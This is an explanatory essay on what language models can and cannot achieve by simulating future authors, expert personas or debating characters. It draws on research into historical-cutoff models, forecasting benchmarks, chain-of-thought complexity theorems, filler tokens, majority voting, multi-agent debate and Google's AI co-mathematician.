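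Many discoveries depend on both reasoning and observation. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists what Einstein started from: the constant speed of light, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the principle that free fall feels like weightlessness, and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Physicists had all of these by 1911. A good enough reasoner could have used them to work out general relativity and predict that the sun's gravity bends starlight, but physicists needed photographs of the 1919 eclipse to confirm the prediction.

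Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the writer Adam Mastroianni, who imagines a brilliant AI in ancient Greece with access to all human knowledge. Asked how to land on the moon, it replies that this is impossible because the moon is a god. The example illustrates how training text limits a model, though perhaps unfairly, since Anaxagoras had already taught that the moon was made of earth. Greek astronomers were able to derive the distance to the moon fairly well, but rocket fuel would have required centuries of chemistry experiments that nobody had done.

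### Fluent invention

A real textbook from 2060 would name the winner of the election, so a model that writes one by accurate prediction gives almost no probability to "the result is not yet known" and spreads the rest over names. If it gives a thousand people 0.1% each, the sampled text will give one of their names as fact, and that name will be right one time in a thousand. The network's probabilities express its uncertainty, but someone who reads a single sample doesn't see them.

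Similarly, a good predictor has learned how researchers write up drug trials, so it will supply a plausible number of patients, a survival rate to one decimal place and a citation in the correct style. A better predictor will make these details more realistic without making them true.

Assistants can sometimes admit ignorance. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a study in which researchers gave a model only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date. For dates after the training data ended, the probability of any answer other than "unknown" fell sharply. But a request for a textbook from 2060 discourages that answer, because such a book wouldn't contain it.

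A user can get some idea of how uncertain the model is by requesting the same book from the future many times. If a hundred versions name ninety different presidents, the names are inventions. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every version may share the same mistaken assumption. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...*, talkie describes our time as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels, and predicts that a second world war is unlikely. Many people in 1930 would have made the same predictions.

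### Committing to an answer too early

janus objected to a more ambitious version of the textbook prompt, which asks for a solution to AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) from 2,000 years in the future. The objection applies even to results that the model could derive. A finished article presents its results in a very different order from the one in which people discovered them. The abstract announces the answer, a tidy argument follows, and the authors leave out most of their false starts. A model writing from left to right therefore has to choose its answer in the first few sentences, before it has written any of the work that might have led there.

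Suppose the article is meant to settle whether a conjecture is true, and the model can only guess at chance without first working through the problem. The abstract will then give the wrong answer half the time. An abstract that claims a proof is most likely to be followed by something that looks like a proof, so the model will go on to argue for its mistake. janus warned that a premature attempt at an answer can turn everything after it into rationalization, and recommended having the model simulate a process of looking for the truth.

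Requesting a research notebook, with its dead ends and corrections, would work better than requesting the article. Letting a model reason before it answers has much the same effect, but neither approach would help it predict the 2056 election.

### Whether a model predicts the future at all

The textbook prompt also depends on the model treating 2060 as a real date. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares the procedure that collects training text to a camera pointed at the world, and the network to a predictor of what the camera will show. The network has to estimate when each document was written, and every document it has seen comes from before the collection stopped. When the prompt asks for a text from 2060, the network might extrapolate from the present to 2060, or it might produce what somebody today would publish under that date. The second is a reasonable prediction, because the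 training data contains many texts presented as coming from the future, all written by people in the past.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* guessed in 2023, from limited evidence, that models mostly wrote such present-day texts. One OpenAI model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it missed obvious clues, such as a report of snow in New York in July. An early draft included an example in which a model seemed to make a better attempt at a hard problem when given a future date. The researchers removed it after further tests left them unsure the effect was real.

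*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated where a model places the present from the verb tenses it associates with different years. The estimate was, on average across 13 models, 0.85 years away from the end of the training data. Models therefore seem to encode an approximate present date, but this result doesn't show whether they would extrapolate from it to 2060.

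A model that predicts only the present will write as a superhuman researcher only if the present could plausibly contain one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests two remedies, the first of which is to train on text in chronological order, so that the network is always trained to predict text later than anything it has seen. *Reading or Remembering?* mentions a small-scale precedent called StoriesLM, which takes the model for each year from 1900 and continues its training on the following year's news. Most of the training under this remedy would involve short jumps in time, which may not prepare a network for a jump of 34 years.

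Developers could instead label every training document with its date and web address, then prompt the model with a future date and a reliable source. This would work only if the network treated the label as genuine, so developers would need to avoid false labels throughout training. Even if it worked, the result might be unwelcome, because the most likely author of an impressive text from 2060 may be an AI.

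### Models trained only on the past

Researchers can test a model's predictions without waiting for the future by training it only on data up to a past date. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Telling a modern model to forget everything since 1911 isn't enough. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a finding that models told to forget something don't behave like models never trained on it. Disguising the problem is also difficult. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a 20-billion-weight model had to identify which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation, such as Einstein's relativity rather than Lorentz's ether theory. Across 60 trials on three historical episodes and two invented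 ones, it was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% when the researchers had renamed everything. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Even with the names changed, the model got relativity right every time, because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ still identifies the theory.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Hla gave the model a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible physics language without connecting the phenomena. The prompts also helped the model, because Hla picked the photoelectric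 effect out of all the puzzles of 1900 already knowing that it would turn out to matter.

These failures are weak evidence about stronger models, because the historical models do poorly at most things. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. It correctly answered 43.3% of a set of easy school science questions, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, answered 77.4%. Luo and colleagues also tested several historical models on events from before the models' own cutoffs. The best of them, talkie, gave the right year and some other correct detail for only 34.5% of the events.

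A success would also be hard to trust, because later facts leak into the training data. talkie correctly answers who was president in 1936 and has some knowledge of the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a source included by mistake, because library records can date a whole series by its first year. Leaks were rare, and no model showed real knowledge of more than 0.9% of the later events they asked about. But one leaked physics textbook would be enough to invalidate Hassabis's test.

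Another way to test these models is to measure how surprising they find later events. Luo and colleagues used short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and calculated

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

If the surprise for a 100-byte description rises from 1.0 to 1.2, the model assigns it a probability about a million times lower. The historical models' surprise started to rise around their cutoffs, while that of a modern Llama model stayed flat. Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on nearly 5,000 events and found that talkie's surprise rose most for the 1950s and 1960s, then leveled off. This is roughly what the information limit predicts, but a rise in surprise doesn't necessarily come from a cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of classical Chinese models, found that surprise at later years also rose in models of older text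 that had no such cutoff, including one whose training collection contained the test text.

Researchers can also use historical models to test how much a network derives from new information in the prompt. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and a hundred attempts at each new problem. The models solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with model size.

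Mullainathan and colleagues found a similar weakness in a model they trained on simulated planetary systems obeying Newton's laws. Zhang Jiaxin reports that the model produced different laws of gravity for different systems, all wrong. The data contained what the model needed, so the information limit doesn't explain this failure. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends more tests in artificial worlds, where researchers know the hidden laws. If AI systems pass these tests and still find no comparable theories in the real world, the remaining theories may be too complex or too hard to test, for people as well as machines.

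### Forecasting

Some future events are partly predictable, and forecasting tests measure how well a model predicts them. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) gives early results from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions on which lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096, and the general public scored about 0.121. Leading models from 2024 scored 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecasts on market questions. A well-calibrated forecaster who was 89% sure of every answer would score about 0.096, and one who was 84% sure would score about 0.136.

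Later systems have come closer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report by the developers of a system that searches for relevant information before forecasting, found no statistically significant difference between the system and superforecasters on ForecastBench, though the report calls the benchmark relatively easy. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026) still says that specialized training and larger models are narrowing the gap without closing it, but the studies it cites as support are from 2025.

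A search engine can ease the information limit by adding recent news to the prompt, but a claim that the author lives in 2060 adds none. Even if the author matched the superforecasters' accuracy and had an 89% chance of being right about each event, a textbook chapter that depended on 20 independent events would be entirely right only about 10% of the time. A forecaster can report the 89%, while the textbook has to present each outcome as settled. For events that haven't happened, a user will therefore learn more by asking the ordinary assistant for probabilities than by asking a historian from 2060 what happened.

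## Reasoning step by step as a way past a single pass

Writing out the steps can let a model find the product of two 20-digit numbers even when it can't produce the answer in a single forward pass. The steps help because of how a forward pass is structured. But no amount of reasoning will let a character know who wins the 2056 election.

### A pass of fixed depth

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text and updates these lists in a fixed series of layers, each working on the results of the one before. In each layer, the network collects information from the lists of earlier tokens, an operation called attention, and then does further arithmetic on each list separately. After the last layer, it turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

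A layer can do an enormous number of calculations at once, as long as none of them depends on the result of another. A longer text gives the network more lists to work on, but no more layers. If a problem needs a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, the network may run out of layers and have to answer before it has finished them.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit. They broke a forward pass into simple operations on one or two numbers and looked for the longest chain in which each operation needs the previous result. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the chain has at most

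$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

operations, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. That gives 11,322 for a single token and 11,662 for 131,072 tokens, an increase of 3%. Most of these operations go into adding up long lists of numbers, so the chain is much shorter if one counts steps of reasoning.

Writing a token gets around the limit. The program adds the token to the input, and the next pass reads it at the first layer, so all the later layers can process it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. The network can also look back at the lists it computed for earlier tokens, but each layer reads only what the layer below produced, so a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a written token.

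Some newer designs instead feed the internal lists back to the first layer, or run the same layers several times in a loop. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that this multiplies the length of the unwritten chain by the number of rounds. Among openly published models that reason in text, they found no chain longer than 17,000 operations on a similar measure. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current models, including its flagship GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

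### Twenty swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 1. Somebody swaps the cups in two positions, then in two more, twenty times in all:

1–3, 2–5, 3–4, 1–2, 4–5, 2–3, 1–5, 3–4, 1–2, 2–4, 3–5, 1–4, 2–3, 1–5, 3–4, 2–5, 1–3, 2–4, 4–5, 1–2.

When the network reasons step by step, it writes down the ball's position after each swap: 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 1, 1, 5, 5, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5. To produce each number, it only has to look up the last position it wrote and the next swap on the list, then check whether the swap involves that position. A list of two thousand swaps would need more tokens, but no single pass would get harder.

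To answer in one pass, the network must have the final 5 ready as soon as it has read the list. It could follow one swap per layer, which would take at least twenty layers. It could also combine neighboring swaps in pairs, reducing twenty swaps to ten rearrangements of the cups, then five, three, two and one. This takes only five rounds, but the network has to handle any of the 120 possible orders of five cups instead of following one ball.

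A large network may therefore be able to track twenty swaps in a single pass, if training has given it suitable weights. But the faster method needs ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million, while the number of layers stays the same. Most complexity theorists believe that no method can avoid this growth entirely, although nobody has proved it.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a harder version of this puzzle, in which each move can rearrange all five objects. The networks solved the task well with written steps, but without them mostly got about 20% right, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. The written steps also gave the networks more to learn from, so Li and colleagues trained a third group to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back into the input. That group didn't solve the task, which suggests that the extra sequential computation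 made the difference.

### The theorems

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that suit massively parallel computation. If it can write intermediate steps, it can imitate an ordinary computer, writing one token for each step of the computer's program.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, made this exact for yes-or-no problems. Let $n$ be the length of the input, $t(n)$ the number of tokens the network writes before it answers, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ the set of problems that some transformer can solve in this way. They proved that

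$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

and

$$\mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2).$$

$\mathsf{TIME}$ and $\mathsf{SPACE}$ are the sets of problems that a Turing machine, a standard idealized computer, can solve within a given amount of time or memory, up to a constant factor. The tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The left-hand side of the first line is a lower bound on what written reasoning can add, and the other bounds are upper limits.

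| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the class for circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can take majority votes |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems that need memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve in one reading, such as the cups |
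| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly $\mathsf{P}$, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

To prove the left-hand side, Merrill and Sabharwal used each token the network writes to record one step of the Turing machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at a given place on the tape, the network looks back to the last time the machine wrote there.

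This proof assumes an idealized form of attention that gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the rest. It also assumes that attention can't include the current token and that the network uses a slightly generalized form of the usual rescaling between layers. The upper bounds don't need these three assumptions. All the results allow the precision of the network's arithmetic to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. The claim that written steps are necessary for puzzles like the cups also depends on the unproved but widely believed conjecture that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than a class called $\mathsf{NC}^1$.

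Li and colleagues proved that a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with $T$ gates can solve, if it writes $T$ tokens and the size of its internal vectors grows in proportion to $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length. In their construction, each token is the output of one gate. Without written steps, the same kind of network can't tell whether a sufficiently long string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Their theorem allows a different network for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all lengths.

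Their work also explains why a very short chain of reasoning adds little. Ten binary tokens can form only 1,024 possible sequences, so a parallel computer can try them all at once and keep the one that is consistent with what the network would have written. A hundred tokens can form about $10^{30}$ sequences, which is too many to try this way.

The general picture had not changed by August 2026. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and those with unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine.

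### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The upper bounds apply to every network of the right type, however it was trained, but the lower bounds only show that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal specified the weights in their proof directly. A developer instead adjusts weights gradually to reduce prediction errors on a large collection of text, and may never get close to the ones in the proof. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their lower bounds don't directly imply that transformers can learn to use written steps effectively.

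Trained networks can also fall short of what one pass allows. Adding up a long list of numbers lies within $\mathsf{TC}^0$, because a circuit can add them in parallel, so the theorems leave open whether a transformer could do it without writing anything down. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models almost exactly this task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. The models then received a series of these words and had to look up each number and keep a running total. The task required no planning and no facts from outside the prompt.

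DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, failed at even four words when it had to answer without written reasoning. R1, a version of V3 trained to reason before answering, managed more than 100. GPT-5 with reasoning managed over 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet was next best with 432. R1's additional training changed its weights, so the comparison with V3 doesn't isolate the effect of writing. But a jump from fewer than four steps to over a hundred, on a task that needs only lookup and addition, would be hard to explain if the written steps didn't account for much of it.

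### Dots in place of reasoning

Written reasoning gives a network more passes and also puts useful intermediate results into the text. Researchers can separate these effects by replacing the reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, which still give the network extra passes but contain no information about the problem.

Filler tokens, such as dots, add computation without making the longest chain of steps much longer. The dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so they can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. They give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, which should help with problems whose parts can be solved at the same time.

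Early results with filler tokens were mostly negative. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that they could match written reasoning on certain artificial tasks, but reported that they did not improve Claude 2's or GPT-3.5's scores on common question-answering and mathematics tests.

Newer models do benefit from filler text. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. On short systems of equations (if *ab* is 51 and *da* is 2*ab* − 21, what is 3*da* − 79?), filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2, another open model, from 18% to 36%. When V3 had to recall a fact and add a number to it, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, its accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. When it had to recall two facts and add them, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler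 placed before the question didn't help, and very long filler made the results worse.

Brauer and colleagues examined the network's internal activity. With filler, the intermediate results of the equations appeared in the same order, from lower to higher layers, as when the network answered at once, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each result appeared just before the network wrote it down. They also copied the activity at the dots from one problem into another. In a test with 100 dots, this raised the first problem's answer from about 96th to about 11th in the network's ranking of possible answers to the second, which shows that the network was using what it had calculated at the dots.

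A model can therefore do a good deal of unseen work on a short problem, but it has to write down some intermediate results if a problem needs a thousand steps in sequence. Results with filler text also make prompts harder to compare, because a longer answer may help a little even if its content is useless.

### Characters who reason aloud

When a language model simulates a schoolboy who writes out his working, he could outdo a simulated prodigy who multiplies without it, because the written steps give the network more passes. For that reason alone, a simulated mathematician who checks every line may beat an oracle who answers in one word. A simulated clerk who writes out the same steps should do about as well as the mathematician.

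Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that fit this explanation. The instruction "let's think step by step" improves answers without describing any expert, and worked examples can help even when the reasoning in them is wrong. A persona prompt may be an indirect way of telling the model to reason step by step. If so, it should help less with models that already write out their reasoning before every answer, as many do after reinforcement learning.

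Suppose the default assistant answers in one token and gets 40% of a test right, while a careful accountant writes 300 tokens and gets 70%. To find out what the accountant contributes, an evaluator should also tell the assistant to write 300 tokens of working. If the assistant then gets 70% as well, the improvement came from writing out the working. If it gets 60%, the remaining ten points may come from the accountant's choice of steps.

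In either case, the network computed all of the accountant's tokens. If $s^*_t$ is the best score the network can get with any allowed prompt in up to $t$ tokens, the accountant can beat $s^*_1$ but, by definition, not $s^*_{300}$. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bounds support the same conclusion without relying on a definition. They hold for anything a transformer writes in $t(n)$ tokens, so no description of a character can make the network exceed them.

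### Mistakes, context and a million steps

The theorems assume that the network carries out every step correctly. Sinha and colleagues work out how far a less reliable network would get. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of $s$ is about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

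If errors are independent, a network that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement that hardly shows on a test of single steps therefore lets the network handle tasks about ten times as long.

Real models did worse than this formula predicts. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first word of the running-total task, but when it had to give each new total without reasoning, its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues found two causes by rewriting the model's earlier answers. Even when they made every earlier answer correct, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so a long context reduced accuracy on its own. When they inserted mistakes, accuracy fell further, and larger models were no more resistant.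 Models that reasoned before each answer weren't affected by earlier mistakes.

Models trained to predict the next token seem to treat an error-filled record as a sign of more errors to come. A model that has just written several wrong totals is continuing a text by a character who is bad at sums. Even if the prompt describes a careful accountant, the wrong totals are evidence against that description.

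A network can also take in only a limited amount of text, called its context. If reading and recording each swap of the cups takes ten tokens, a context of 131,072 tokens fills up after about 13,000 swaps. A program can get around this by starting a fresh context and passing on only the ball's current position.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this method to an extreme. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, it takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves. According to earlier work they cite, leading reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require at least 1,048,575 moves.

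Their program called GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, separately for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current arrangement of disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new arrangement. The program discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were more often wrong. It sampled replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and a single wrong answer has the rest, a lead of $k$ votes picks the right one with probability

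$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect solution without voting is about 1 in $10^{456}$. Requiring a three-vote lead at each step raises it to about 99.9%. The actual run finished without an error, although one step took 18 rounds of votes.

The calculation requires mistakes to be independent, and for this puzzle they nearly were. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. Meyerson and colleagues also gave each call one tiny task instead of a humanlike role, so the program achieved its long run of correct steps without any expert character.

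But the researchers supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the problem, and they describe the result as a test of execution rather than insight. Models often suggest this strategy themselves, so supplying it helped only modestly here, but nobody could supply one for an unsolved problem.

Voting also fails here, as it does among chess players who fall into the same trap, because it favors a wrong step that is more popular than the right one. More votes won't produce a step that the network never proposes.

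Some problems would take too many steps even for a network that made no mistakes. Nobody knows how to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with their length. A character trying to factor a 2,000-digit number aloud, using any published method, would run out of time long before she finished.

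## Several characters working on one problem

A user can have the model write several characters who work on a problem together, instead of having one character reason for longer. For example, a physicist might propose an answer, a skeptic might criticize it, and an editor might decide who is right. If the group solves problems that none of its members can solve alone, it is in some sense more capable than any of them, even though the same model writes all the characters.

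### Ways to arrange the characters

In the simplest arrangement, the model writes all the characters in one text. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) call this Solo Performance Prompting in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*. Their prompt gives an instruction and two worked examples. The model first lists the participants the task calls for, including a leader called AI Assistant. The participants then share what they know. Finally, the leader drafts an answer, asks the others for criticism, and revises the draft until they are satisfied.

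In one test, Wang, Mao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a story that included the answers to several trivia questions. When one question asked for the last song on the second album by the singer Jay Chou, GPT-4 invented a Jay Chou fan who supplied the title. With ten questions per story, GPT-4 included 77.0% of the answers when given only the task, 68.5% when it planned first, and 84.7% when it invented characters to help. On logic puzzles, the scores for the same three methods were 57.7%, 65.8% and 68.3%, so most of the gain there came from step-by-step reasoning without characters. The researchers found no such benefit from invented characters in GPT-3.5 or a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

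Du, Li and colleagues (2023) used separate copies of ChatGPT in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each copy first answered alone. A program then showed it the other copies' answers, asked it to update its own, and repeated this step. One question asked for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 and another 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595, which is correct.

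Other programs give the copies unequal roles. In a 2023 design by Tian Liang and colleagues, two debaters take opposing sides, and a judge picks a winner or asks for another round. In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found two ways discussions like these fail. Sometimes the judge picks the wrong side. More often, a copy that started with the right answer abandons it after reading wrong ones.

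The largest arrangement is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a thought experiment by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A person has limited time to answer a question but can pass smaller questions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. In 2019 the pseudonymous writer Gurkenglas suggested that if a successor to GPT-2 could sustain one side of the conversation in a Turing test, people could use it to run an HCH of AI safety researchers.

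Nobody in such a tree has to be cleverer than the people who wrote the training text, so HCH would avoid the training-text limit on individual characters. But if everyone consults ten others and there are five levels below the first person, the tree contains 111,111 people. If each has one chance in a thousand of making a mistake that ruins the final answer, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in $10^{48}$. The tree would therefore need a great deal of checking. Nobody knows whether every hard problem can be split into pieces small enough for one person.

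### Where a gain could come from

A group of characters writes more text than one character, so the model runs more forward passes. The group can also divide up a task that is too long for one context, as the program that solved the Towers of Hanoi did. Neither advantage depends on the characters being different people.

Another possible gain comes from independent errors. Suppose that $n$ samples, with $n$ odd, each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

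$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is 70%, five votes give 84% and twenty-five give 98%.

Samples from one network tend to share errors, though. Suppose that a fifth of the questions are traps, which each sample gets right only 10% of the time, and that each sample gets 85% of the others right. A single sample still averages 70%, but voting now helps much less:

| Votes | Independent errors | Shared errors |
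|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

Extra votes make the group more certain of the wrong answer to every trap question.

Groups can also gain when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Suppose a solver finds the right answer in 5% of attempts. With a perfect checker, fifty independent attempts will produce a verified answer 92% of the time, even if a vote would favor a common mistake. If the checker also accepts one wrong answer in ten, the first answer it accepts will be right only about 34% of the time. Reducing that error rate to one in a hundred raises the figure to 84%. A checker is therefore useful only if it rarely accepts wrong answers, which is hard to guarantee when the checker and the solver are the same network.

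### Debate against repeated sampling

Du and colleagues reported large gains from debate. On 100 arithmetic problems, one copy of the model got 67% right, a majority vote got 69%, and a debate among three copies got 82%. On 100 school mathematics problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. But a vote among three copies takes three replies, while two rounds of debate take at least six, so the vote may have used less computation than the debate.

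Debate can also produce a correct answer that no participant first proposed, which voting can't. Du and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Bard, an early Google assistant, how long a download would take if a forced restart made it begin again. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's attempt, ChatGPT gave the correct answer of 160.

Wang, Wang and colleagues compared discussions among copies of GPT-3.5 with a single copy on common-sense, mathematical and logical questions. Without a worked example in the prompt, a single copy averaged 67.4% and three debating copies averaged 71.7%. With an example, the single copy averaged 75.6%, and the four kinds of discussion they tested ranged from 70.0% to 74.5%. Adding an example therefore helped a single copy at least as much as adding debaters did. The single copy also used less computation.

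*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025; originally titled *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*) made a more direct comparison, testing five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models and about six model calls per question. Each method beat a single copy reasoning step by step in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Where voting was possible, sampling the single copy repeatedly and taking its most common answer usually did best. On MMLU, for example, GPT-4o mini scored 74.7% with Du and colleagues' debate method, 80.7% with one step-by-step answer, and 82.1% with voting.

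The vote still generally scored higher when the methods used similar numbers of tokens, though debate did better on some tests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Du and colleagues' debate method scored 75.4% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 74.0% for the vote.

Some of the debate methods corrected many wrong answers but also changed many right answers to wrong ones. In one example, three copies of the model had to choose a word for what someone having fun feels. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading one another's answers, all three switched words, so the majority answer became "laughter".

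These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, which, unlike newer ones, didn't reason at length before answering. The results give good reason not to assume that debate is worth the extra computation, but they don't show how much it would help a current model on a problem that takes hours.

### Whether the personas add anything

Voting among samples from a single prompt can't correct the answers to the trap questions, but a different character might approach them differently. If a physicist character gets the traps right and does as well as the others elsewhere, the user has no reason to consult the others. A mixed panel is worth having only if each character gets some questions right that others get wrong, and the group can tell which answers to trust.

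Du and colleagues told copies of the model to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician. The MMLU score rose from 71.1% to 74.2%, or about three more right answers out of 100 questions. That gain is smaller than the reported uncertainty on the first score, which was 4.6 points either way.

The results from Zhang, Cui and colleagues show no clear benefit from roles either. With GPT-4o mini, Du and colleagues' method, which assigns no roles, averaged 74.3% across the nine benchmarks. Two designs with distinct roles averaged 74.8% and 75.7%, and the debaters-and-judge design averaged about 67.5%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of roles, because the designs differ in other ways. For example, the one that reached 75.7% could also run the programs it wrote.

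The Jay Chou fan may have helped simply because the fan wrote down the song title before the story began. A plain instruction to answer all the trivia questions first and then write the story might have worked as well, but Wang, Mao and colleagues didn't test one. Instead, they compared against prompts for a plan or a revision. To isolate the effect of personas, researchers would have to change only the descriptions of the characters and keep the number of samples, their length and the method of combining them the same.

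Using different networks is another way to get different errors. Zhang, Cui and colleagues drew each debater's reply at random from GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B. Under Du and colleagues' debate method, the mixed group averaged 76.7%, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o mini debating itself and 69.9% for Llama. Mixing the models improved the debate, but it still did no better than a single GPT-4o mini reasoning step by step, for which the reported scores average 77.0%.

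### Google's AI co-mathematician

The strongest recent case for groups comes from *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of agents that do far more than debate. In this system, built on Google's Gemini models, a project coordinator agrees on goals with the user and assigns each to another coordinator. Those coordinators can search the literature, have a coding agent write and run programs, or send a proof to Gemini Deep Think, a Google system specialized in hard reasoning. Reviewer agents then criticize each report, and a coordinator can't mark its work complete until all the reviewers approve.

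Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the co-mathematician on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Epoch flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley in May 2025 to devise problems that would occupy a professional or a very gifted graduate student. The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48, or 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had scored 19%. It solved three problems that no previously tested system had solved, but missed two that others had.

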